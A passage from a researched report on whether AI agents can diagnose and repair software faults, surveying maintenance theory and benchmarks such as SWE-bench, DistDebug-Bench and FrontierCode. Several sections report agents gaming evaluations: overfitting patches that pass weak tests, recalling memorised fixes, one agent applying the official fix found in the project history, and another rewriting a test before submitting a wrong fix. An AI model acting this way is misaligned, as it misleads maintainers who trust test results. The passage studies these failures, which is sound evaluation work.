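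Supporters of the checking view can answer that people still made the decisions in these examples. Meta's engineer chose which faults to worry about, and people at Cognition reviewed the agent's finding before reporting it. Osmani adds a problem that more automatic testing makes worse. If an agent changes how a program behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match, the tests pass without showing whether all those updates were necessary. Kapoor and colleagues take a softer view of bottlenecks in general. They treat finding a bottleneck as the start of an analysis, then ask how to speed up that step. Their example is drug testing, but a software team could ask the same about code review.

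This view would be much less plausible if maintainers had begun to merge agents' patches after only a glance, and those patches caused no more regressions than closely reviewed ones. It would be similarly weakened if reviewing time per repair fell steadily, at roughly the same rate as the effort of writing the patch.

### The understanding view: software will become harder to maintain

The oldest part of this argument comes from Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, which sets out eight laws he developed over some twenty years, starting from a study of how IBM's operating system OS/360 grew. They apply to software that does a job in the real world, like the pump payment system. Such a program becomes less satisfactory unless its maintainers continually adapt it. Each change adds connections between parts, so the program becomes more complex unless somebody works to simplify it.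 Growth slows whether or not the team does this work, because simplifying the program takes time away from extending it, and complexity makes it harder to extend. Another law is that the more changes a release contains, the harder it is for everyone involved to understand it.

"Laws" is a strong word for these. Lehman concedes that he did not derive them from statistical models, that the best of the five or so systems he studied had only about twenty data points, and that he chose the term partly by intuition. Later researchers have confirmed some laws better than others. They are best read as a theory of what tends to happen when nobody works to prevent it.

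Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, explains why pushing back takes more than access to the code. He argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that nobody can write all of it down. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to fit in a change.

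One of his cases is about debugging a large system for monitoring industrial production. A group of the vendor's programmers, who had installed the system and diagnosed its faults since the design stage, worked almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the vendor's group solved easily.

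In another case, a team was extending a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The team had the complete code and lengthy design notes from the original developers, but several of its major proposals would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The original developers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Naur's point matters for AI repair because the same change in behaviour can usually be made in many correct ways, and only some of them fit the theory of the program. A patch that doesn't fit can remove a fault and still leave the code harder to repair next time.

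Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated what they could and left the rest to a human operator. The operator had to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and then take over when the automatic system could not cope. Skills fade without use, so the operator would be out of practice when the hardest problems arose. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training people. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her observations to people who supervise AI agents. The comparison fits an engineer facing a sudden outage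 better than one reviewing a patch, since a reviewer can usually take time to investigate.

In 2026, several writers described these ideas as forms of debt. On 9 February, the software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) described "cognitive debt", which builds up in developers' minds when a project moves faster than their understanding of it. The more familiar term, technical debt, refers to shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. According to LeadDev, Storey explains that clean, well-tested code can carry cognitive debt too. On 14 March, Osmani defined "comprehension debt" as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. Osmani explains that a senior engineer used to be able to review code faster than a junior one could write it, and that reading it spread knowledge through the team. With AI, the junior engineer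 can produce code faster than the senior one can properly check it.

Their combined case has four premises:

1. Software in use keeps changing, and it grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent it.
2. Repairing it safely depends on an understanding that people hold and cannot fully write down.
3. People gain and keep that understanding by writing, debugging and reviewing the code themselves.
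4. Agents increase the amount of code and the number of changes while people do less of this work.

On this view, understanding will fall further and further behind the code, and the faults agents cannot repair will become harder and more expensive for people to repair.

There is little direct evidence so far. Storey describes a team of students building a product for a course who, by the seventh or eighth week, could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but nobody could explain the reasons for certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. This was only one team of beginners, and Storey does not say how much of their code AI had written. Osmani cites an Anthropic experiment in which engineers who used AI while learning a new library scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards. That supports the third premise, at least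 for newcomers to a piece of code, but it does not show what happens to a team over several years.

Some of Storey's readers replied that this is just engineering. Michael Würsch and others argued that clear specifications, rigorous reviews, extensive testing and explicit documentation should prevent the loss of knowledge. In a second post on 18 February, Storey (2026) agreed in principle but answered that incentives are changing, because AI makes new code so easy to produce that even a disciplined team must deliberately hold back. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, questions whether debt is always bad, comparing it to the leverage investors take on. A start-up looking for its first customers may be right to work faster now and accept more maintenance later, provided it understands the risk.

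A more basic challenge is that people may no longer need to hold the theory. If an agent can read the whole program, explain any part of it on request and repair it, a team might manage with much less understanding of its own. Storey partly accepts this. She lists AI agents alongside people, documentation and tests as places where knowledge of a system now resides, and she thinks AI could help teams keep track of what they know. Lehman and Naur also allow for replacing a program instead of maintaining it. Under the 1974 wording of Lehman's first law, given in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), a system keeps changing until it is cheaper to replace it. Naur thought a new team should normally discard a dead program and write its own, because recovering the old theory would cost at least as much. If agents make rewriting cheap, teams could do it much more often.

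Naur would presumably say that an agent with only the code and its documentation is in the same position as the team extending the compiler. He held that recovering a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". But he was writing about people, who could not reread an entire program for every change or try hundreds of small experiments on it, so whether the claim holds for agents is an empirical question. Naur recommended rewriting because the new team would build a theory as it worked, but if agents write the new program, no team builds that theory. A rewrite may also lose behaviour that users depend on but nobody recorded.

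The understanding view would be less plausible if teams that had relied on agents for several years could still diagnose unfamiliar failures as quickly as before, including failures the agents had failed to fix. It would also be less plausible if the effort needed for an ordinary change did not rise as agents wrote more of the code.

### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can settle, at least in part.

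1. **Can AI models find the cause of a fault?** The automation view needs them to do so in large systems they have not seen before, including when the cause is a configuration setting or bad data. The checking view could survive a yes. The understanding view would be weaker, since a team could then lean on agents for the diagnoses it can no longer make.
2. **Does a repair that passes the tests fix the fault?** If it nearly always does, reviewers have much less to catch and the checking view loses most of its force. If it often doesn't, running more attempts in parallel mainly produces more wrong patches that look right.
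3. **What do repair agents achieve in working teams?** Gains on benchmarks could turn into more working repairs with less effort, or into a longer queue for reviewers.
4. **Are security flaws fixed as fast as AI finds them?** A security flaw is often a clear case of wrong behaviour, so agents should do well here if the automation view is right. A growing backlog would point to review and release as the limit.
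5. **Does AI increase or reduce the total work of maintenance?** Agents could do most debugging and still leave people with more to maintain, if the amount of software grows faster than the effort per repair falls.
6. **Do developers keep the understanding that debugging needs?** The understanding view depends on the answer more than either of the others does. It matters to the checking view as well, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the code cannot judge a patch to it.
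7. **Who is responsible when a machine's repair fails?** Some person or company will usually have to answer for the damage. The dispute is over whether anyone in that position can realistically have checked the repair, and whether the rules of projects, contracts and the law require them to.

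## Can AI models find the cause of a fault?

In a short program with a precise description of what it should do, current models find a single faulty line almost every time. They do less well as programs get longer and descriptions get vaguer. Given only a brief report of a failure in a running system, they may make up a plausible cause. Most repair benchmarks don't measure whether a model found the real cause, because they record only whether the tests pass. The best evidence comes from studies in which the agent has to say where the fault is.

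### Short programs

In October 2026, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues tested whether a coding agent could locate planted faults, in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* They took 144 Python solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and made 610 faulty copies, each with one expression changed on one line. For example, a number might be off by one, or an `and` might replace an `or`. The agent saw the exercise's description and the faulty program, but not the tests that the program failed, and had to name the faulty line.

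Solutions to these exercises are public, so a model may have seen them in training. It could then detect a planted fault as a difference from the solution it remembers, without working out what the program does. To test for this, the researchers created 3,022 more programs by rewriting the originals. They renamed variables, split up expressions, restructured loops and conditions, added code that has no effect, or combined these changes. Each rewritten program still failed the same check, and undoing the planted change still made it pass. An agent that relied on remembered text should be less accurate on the rewritten programs, even though they behave the same as the originals.

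The agents used OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Each attempted every program twice under each of three conditions, for a total of 65,376 runs. The agents had no tools, optional tools (a debugger and a way to run short scripts), or the same tools and an instruction to gather evidence with them before answering. The last column of the table compares the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process, with and without that instruction.

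| Model | Originals, no tools | Rewritten, no tools | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, tools encouraged | Tokens, encouraged against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 27.0 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 14.7 times |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18.4 times |

Rewriting the programs reduced accuracy only slightly. Renaming the variables left only 40% of the original four-token sequences intact but had no clear effect on accuracy. Most of the losses came from programs with restructured loops and conditions, where a test such as `x > 0` became `not (not (x > 0))`. In about 70% of the new errors in those programs, the agents identified a doubly negated condition as the fault. The agents were told that each program contained one planted fault, and a double negative looks like a planted fault. Running the program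 shows that the double negative is harmless, which would explain why access to tools restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

Older models did much worse on this kind of test. Daxerer and colleagues cite experiments by Haroon and colleagues in which models missed 78% of the faults they had located in the original programs once those programs were rewritten. The programs were much longer, averaging 250 lines, so improvements in the models may not explain the whole difference.

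The results are evidence against simple copying from memory, but Daxerer and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may still have been familiar with the exercises. The exercise descriptions stayed the same, so an agent that recognised one could recall how the usual solution works and look for the line that differs from it.

Encouraging the agents to use the debugger helped little for the extra work it took. On the rewritten programs, Luna 6 gained 2.1 percentage points and Sol 6.1 gained nothing. When the tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on those programs. They mostly ran short scripts or read the code, and still got most of the gain from having tools. Using a stronger model helped more than adding a debugger, since Sol 6.1 without tools was faster and more accurate than either of the other models with tools.

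The study leaves out much of what makes debugging hard. The typical faulty program had 12 to 14 lines, so the agent had no repository to search. It was told that there was exactly one fault, and it had a precise description of the correct behaviour. Someone maintaining a large system may start from a vague complaint and have to search thousands of files for several faults that affect one another. These models no longer have serious trouble following the logic of a few lines, but that is only one part of finding a cause.

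### What a debugger adds in larger programs

Outside short exercises, the evidence on whether debuggers help AI models is mixed. In March 2025, *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues) gave agents access to Python's standard debugger. It found no clear overall effect on 133 short programming exercises, although GPT-4o's success rate fell from 76% to 70%. On ten faulty scripts that the researchers wrote to suit a debugger, agents often did better with one. In tests on real repositories, as Daxerer and colleagues summarise them, the debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

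AI agents struggle to use debuggers partly because these tools were designed for people. A developer can easily step through a program line by line, but an agent needs a full call to the model for each step and sees only a fragment of the program's state each time. In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that exchanged 29 messages with a debugger and made no clear progress. They built an interface that returns the record of a whole function call at once, including its inputs, every line that ran, the values that changed and the result. With this interface, two existing agents solved 6.2 to 18.5% more tasks.

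*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) used a second agent to operate the debugger and answer the main agent's questions, such as what value a variable had at a certain line. In one example, a Python library crashed when a user asked it for a random date up to a week ago. Working alone, the main agent repeatedly added print statements, then rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix. With the second agent's help, it learned that the crash happened because a function meant to return the current time was returning 1 January 1970.

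Four set-ups were tried on 186 real faults in Java programs. The table shows the share of faults for which the final patch passed the tests.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Main agent has the debugger | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Second agent has it, use optional | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Second agent has it, use required before editing | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

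Giving the main agent the debugger did not change results for two models and worsened them for the third. The large gains came only when the main agent had to ask the second agent a question before it could edit a file. Some of that benefit may come from having to investigate first, regardless of the tool. Finding the cause did not guarantee a repair. In 17 of the 50 failed attempts that Garg and Huang examined, the second agent had answered correctly, but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete patch.

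*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, November 2026) reported a less favourable result. It compared an agent that had a debugger with an otherwise similar one that had a shell and could run any command. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 56.7% with the shell and 40.3% with the debugger, while Nemotron-3-Ultra solved 56.7% and 49.6%. Agents with both tools did no better than those with only the shell.

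A single run of each agent suggested that the agent with the debugger could solve some tasks that the agent with the shell could not, but three runs of each showed that most of this difference was chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeded was 64.7% when both used the shell and 60.0% when one used the shell and the other used the debugger. Magnuson and colleagues note that earlier comparisons, including the one by Garg and Huang, often relied on single runs. Their own study covers only Python and two models that anyone can download, and few of its tasks involve large repairs.

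The best case for debuggers comes from C and C++ programs, where a fault can corrupt memory long before anything crashes. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, which runs programs written in Ruby. The faulty code removed a method but left it in a cache, a store of recently used items. Much later, a call in another file fetched the stale entry and crashed. The crash report did not include the function at fault. An agent that only reads code tends to get stuck at the crash, whereas one with a debugger can replay the run backwards to find when the bad entry appeared.

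Sun and colleagues built a system that gives a model a debugger and advice for each type of error. It patched about 90% of 200 real security flaws, compared with 57.5% and 67.5% for two earlier systems, and they found that both the debugger and the advice contributed. In every case the agent started with an input that reliably caused the crash, so someone had already reproduced the failure.

These findings are consistent if a debugger helps mainly when the information needed to find the cause is hard to get by reading the code or printing a few values. That is often the case with corrupted memory, but rarely with a 13-line exercise. Most Python repairs are probably more like the exercise, which would explain why a shell is usually enough.

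### Correcting a fault or rewriting around it

A model can also remove a fault without locating it, by rewriting the whole function from its description. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measured how often this happens by giving models programs with one to four planted single-line faults and telling them to change as little as possible. Besides running the tests, it scored the repairs on precision and recall. Precision is the share of changed lines that the repair needed, with some allowance for longer but valid repairs. Recall is the share of planted faults that the model fixed. If a model corrected the faulty line in `page_count` and also changed nine correct lines, its precision would be 10%.

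GPT-5.1-Codex passed all the tests on 76.1% of the programs, but its precision was only 39.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same pass rate, 75.7%, with a precision of 71.8%. Test results alone would make these two models look equally good at debugging. Claude Code's precision was about 50% even when it could run the tests and see the errors. The mismatch between pass rates and precision persisted on longer faults and with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

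Low precision doesn't prove that a model failed to find the fault, because the model may have found the faulty line and rewritten the rest anyway. There is some evidence of real rewriting. To calculate recall, the researchers put each part of a patch separately into an otherwise correct program. GPT-5.1-Codex's recall, 71.7%, was lower than its pass rate, so some of its patches must have worked as a whole but not in parts. The figures also understate how well all nine models in the main comparison would do on ordinary faults, because the researchers removed the programs that at least seven of them repaired perfectly.

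Rewriting a function does little harm in an exercise, but in an old payment system each unnecessary change gives reviewers more to read and may remove behaviour that users depend on. Rewriting also leaves the team without an explanation of what went wrong, so nobody knows where else to look for the same mistake.

### Large systems and vague reports

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested diagnosis in much larger programs. It used 120 real faults from 11 distributed systems, which run across many computers and provide services such as storage. The agent received the incident report, any attached logs or crash traces, and the code as it stood before the fix, and had to name the blocks of code responsible. Three people had independently marked the correct blocks after seeing the developers' fix. The median block was four lines long, and nearly half of the faults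 involved more than one block.

GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 72.6% of the faulty blocks, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%. The older o4-mini found 42.1% with the same harness. Astra found the right file 86.1% of the time, but fewer than half of the blocks it named were at fault. The scoring is slightly harsh, since four of 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that scored zero explained the failure correctly but blamed a different piece of code. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete.

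An agent's success depended heavily on the report. Among faults with no useful crash trace, Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named the faulty function and 65.6% when it named none of the code responsible. The drivers in New Zealand could say only that the pumps refused their cards, whereas a report that the date routine rejected 29 February would have contained most of the diagnosis. Agents' scores on benchmarks built from well-written reports therefore partly reflect work done by the person who reported the fault.

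Jiang and colleagues attribute many of the errors to tunnel vision, in which an agent settles early on a plausible explanation and keeps developing it. One failure in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, left a decisive error message in a log. Agents opened that log early in both successful and failed runs. In the successful runs they searched it for "Exception", while in the failed runs they looked at particular lines or at entries about how the servers elect a leader, and found irrelevant errors.

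The agent ended up blaming files other than the first two it had opened in only 21% of the 124 runs whose steps could be analysed. Some of this is expected, because an agent has no reason to change a first guess that is right. But the choice of first search also made the results unstable. Over three attempts at each of 120 faults, Astra's score varied substantially on 14 faults and GPT-5.5's on 23.

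Real faults from public projects pose another problem because their fixes are public too. Jiang and colleagues flagged 102 of 360 runs by GPT-5.4 because the original issue number appeared in the agent's work. Removing the project's later history cut the number of flagged runs to 4. In an early run by Magnuson and colleagues, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and applied it. Both teams closed these routes, but they can't remove what a model may have learned about the fixes in training.

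### Failures in running systems

To find the root cause of a fault in a live service, an engineer has to compare logs (messages that programs record as they run), metrics such as response times and error rates, and the record of recent changes. Several benchmarks test this work, but they accept quite different kinds of answer. In OpenRCA, according to Jiang and colleagues, the model has to identify the faulty service, machine or resource. An engineer then knows where to look but still has to find the code or setting responsible.

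*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gives an example of a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Users of a cloud service could not upload files. Working from the incident report, the model correctly identified file upload as the affected part but attributed the failure to an unspecified "backend service, API, or database" issue. The actual cause was a configuration change in the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The answer still scored well because the usual automatic scores count words shared with the correct answer, and most of the shared words described the symptom. Models in the study often left out technical details, repeated the report or invented a plausible cause. The paper attributes most errors to a lack of information in the reports, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that can query the system.

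*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Agents worked on a live system with faults injected at different layers and the background noise that real systems produce. Across 90 problems, their results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure, so an average score can hide whole classes of failure that an agent handles badly.

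*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to real operations. Most benchmarks give the agent one fault to diagnose, so it knows in advance that something is wrong and that there is a single cause. In *SRE-Marathon*, the agent looks after a running system in which about 60 faults occur on a schedule. It runs at fixed intervals and reads the alerts that have accumulated. The faults overlap, and some come from changes to code or configuration.

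The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, but the score measures more than diagnosis. Tian and colleagues report that agents often worked out which alerts belonged together and where the fault was, but almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. In that setting, agents had less trouble finding the cause than acting on it in time. This counts against leaving an agent in charge overnight, but an engineer who receives a correct location within minutes could still save a lot of time.

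### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent cannot diagnose a failure that nobody has reported to it. Cao, Deng and Kersting studied this problem in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (November 2026). Agents wrote programs that then ran with no model monitoring them. The programs played two arcade games and a survival game, added and removed servers to match demand, or compiled a daily report from several apps. Some agents were told to include checks on whatever their programs relied on. The researchers then changed the environment in ways that left the task possible, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance.

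Most of the checks were poor. Those written by Codex, running Sol 6.1, missed 52% and 55% of the failures in the two arcade games, 64% in the server task and 89% in the report task. They caught every failure only in the survival game, which had just eight. Yet when the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it usually repaired the program. Of the failures that had raised no alarm, it fixed 69 of 77 in one arcade game, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in the report task.

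The signs of failure were often easy to see. In the arcade games and the server task, a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7 to 9% of the failures. For the petrol pumps, the equivalent would be an alarm when card payments fell below half of a normal day's. When Codex had the records from one game, it correctly judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failing episodes, and wrongly did so in 9% of the episodes where the change was harmless.

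The main weakness was therefore the agents' choice of checks. Outside the report task, the standard instructions did not mention that the program would run unattended or that an alarm would call its author back. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that only its checks would call it back, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to zero in the report task. Three open models given the same information still missed 84 to 100% of failures.

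A few changes to the environment caused most of the failures in the game with the most data, so a different set of changes could easily shift the exact percentages. It is more certain that companies letting agents write their monitoring should tell the agents what the alarms are for, and should also watch the outcome customers care about.

### A test for large systems

To settle the question for large systems, a test could start from the continuous set-up that Tian and colleagues used and change it in five ways:

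1. **Use new failures from private systems.** With no public report or fix, the agent has nothing to remember or look up.
2. **Mix the causes.** Code, configuration, data and outside services should all be at fault at some point, sometimes together. There should also be quiet periods in which nothing is wrong.
3. **Vary the report.** Some failures should come with a detailed account, some with one vague complaint, and some with no report at all, as in *Active-SWE* (2026), a set of 1,663 repair tasks without issue reports.
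4. **Ask for the cause before the repair, and check it by experiment.** On a copy of the system, undoing the named cause should stop the failure, and restoring it should bring the failure back.
5. **Give engineers the same failures, access and time.** Some should know the system well and some should be new to it. Agents should attempt each failure several times, and false alarms and wrong accusations should count against both.

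The most informative result would be the agents' score on failures whose reports don't mention any of the code or settings responsible. If agents matched the experienced engineers on these failures in nearly every attempt, a team could rely on the agents for diagnosis. If they matched only the newcomers, they would still be useful, but the team would need to keep people who know the system. If they did well only when the report pointed to the right place, someone would still have to do much of the diagnosis before the agents could start.

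## Does a repair that passes the tests fix the fault?

A repair that passes the tests often fixes the fault, but passing is weak evidence when the tests check little of what the program does. Researchers who re-examined GenProg's patches in 2015 found that nearly all the ones that passed were wrong. Ten years later, agents' patches were much better, but maintainers would still have rejected about half of those that passed, many for untidy code. Generated tests, independent review and formal proof catch more of the wrong patches, but all three depend on someone knowing what the program should do.

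### Overfitting patches

Suppose the shopping site tests `page_count` only with 100 and 101 products, at 25 to a page. The original code fails the second test, and an agent submits this patch:

`return total // size + total % size`

In Python, `%` gives the remainder of a division. For 100 products the remainder is 0 and the function returns 4 pages, and for 101 the remainder is 1 and it returns 5, so both tests pass. But for 102 products it returns 6 pages instead of 5, and for 124 it returns 28, of which 23 are empty.

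Researchers call this an overfitting patch because it fits the available tests but is still wrong. The term comes from statistics, where a curve can run through every point in a sample and predict other points badly. This patch gives the right answer only when the remainder is 0 or 1, which happens for two of every 25 totals. It passes because the tests happen to use one total with each of those remainders.

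### GenProg's patches re-examined

GenProg, which edited programs at random until the tests passed, provided the first large demonstration that a repair can pass the tests without fixing the fault. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 faults. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of those faults (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*).

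Much of the trouble was in the test scripts. For 37 of the 55 faults, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some scripts checked only the program's exit code, the number it returns when it stops (0 if all went well), so a patch could pass by making the program quit early. The other 18 faults had patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, but for 16 of these faults the patches were still wrong.

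Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to removing something from the program. Some removed features that users wanted, and others opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 faults and correct patches for 3, more than GenProg in both cases.

The researchers also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed the wrong patches. It found no patches at all, probably because it could not write most of the correct ones. A newer system's range of possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the faults, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those.

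Developers had worked with the same test suites without deleting large parts of their programs. As Qi and colleagues point out, a suite that is good enough for people may not be good enough for a tool with less context. A developer who repairs `page_count` is thinking about pages, and is unlikely to add a remainder to a page count. A language model also has some of this context, including roughly what a page is, so GenProg's poor record is weak evidence of how often today's agents overfit.

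### SWE-bench and its audits

Each SWE-bench task gives the agent the text of an issue that a project has already resolved and the code as it stood before the fix. SWE-bench then runs hidden tests on the agent's patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is properly fixed. Others passed before the fix and should still pass. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

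The tests mostly come from the pull request that fixed the issue, so they can pass wrong patches and fail correct ones. If the hidden tests for `page_count` used only 100 and 101 products, the overfitting patch would pass. If they called a helper function that the original developer had named `round_up`, a correct patch without a function of that name would fail.

The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted scores on it with nearly every major release. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

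OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what an audit found that February. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct patch need not have. For one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions.
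- In 18.8%, the tests covered things the description left out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all the other tasks are sound, a model that worked only from the issue text would be unlikely to score above 84%, and the leading score was already close to that.

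Some of that score came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework, had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies could reproduce from the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

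OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

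The flaws push scores in both directions, as the page-count function can illustrate:

| Flaw | In the page-count example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test is too strict | It calls a helper that must be named `round_up` | Correct patches fail |
| Description leaves out a requirement | The test also expects one page for an empty shop | Correct patches fail |
| Test covers too little | It tries only 100 and 101 products | Wrong patches pass |
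| Description is misleading | It asks for "one more page", but the test expects rounding up | Patches that follow the description fail |

The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Agents seem to be worse than people at noticing when a test would accept an incorrect fix.

The top model's score of 80.3% suggests that broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones, and all of them, would score 70%. The top model must therefore have passed tasks that reviewers consider broken, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed tests that checked too little, guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the fix, although OpenAI had found less sign of memorised fixes in this benchmark. The share of issues the model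 can actually fix could be higher or lower than its score.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more direct test. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years ago. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a machine had written each submission. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, and METR used that figure to correct for how much reviewers' decisions vary.

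After the correction, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The agents' success rate across all tasks was 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the test results.

Not all of the rejected patches were wrong. The maintainers gave three main reasons: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. As models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Untidy code matters for later maintenance, but an untidy patch may stop the failure for users just as well as a neat one, so "half unfit to merge" overstates how often a passing patch leaves the fault in place.

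The agents also got only one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor could, and METR warns against treating the result as a basic limit on what they can do. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so by December 2026 the agents tested were over a year old.

METR found much less evidence that the tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a test can be unfair even when the patch that fails it is wrong, and OpenAI deliberately looked for unfair tests in the tasks most likely to have them.

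The best evidence on whether more recent models' patches are fit to merge comes from Cognition's benchmark, FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's experiments as a reason for building it. Some of the maintainers' marking criteria are blockers, which maintainers would insist on before merging. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and the other criteria add to the score only if the patch meets every blocker.

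One task is to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. Users would see no difference unless someone later changed where the function sends its output, which would separate the first line from the rest. No ordinary test catches this, and the maintainer considers it a reason to reject the patch.

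In the October 2026 version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the next best model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. These are average marks, not the percentage of patches fit to merge. No patch can score above 100%, and one that misses a blocker scores zero, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more.

The standard is also higher than the one projects apply in practice. Cognition reports that in 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because its audits kept finding cases that the merged code didn't handle. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a guide to the previous version, takes its figures from Cognition's own leaderboard. The October results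 don't cover models released since then.

A much smaller benchmark gives similarly modest scores. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on ten tasks from companies' private code. In one task, invoices were going out without tax, and the correct tax depended on rules that varied by business. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, resolving 38.8% of tasks over eight runs of each, while GPT-6 Astra resolved 33.8%. Because the code is private, no model can have memorised the fixes. But ten tasks is very few, and some involve more than repairing a fault.

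Scores drop from about 80% on SWE-bench Pro to about 40% on these benchmarks partly because the marking is stricter, but also because the tasks are harder and their instructions vaguer. The drop therefore doesn't show that half of the patches that pass on SWE-bench Pro are bad.

### Repeated repair without tests

Tests can also stop an agent from undoing good work during repair. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied repair without tests. They took 800 C++ programs submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not, and had a model look for a bug, fix it, and then start again on the result, for up to 100 rounds. The model saw only the current program, with no memory of earlier rounds and no description of the contest problem.

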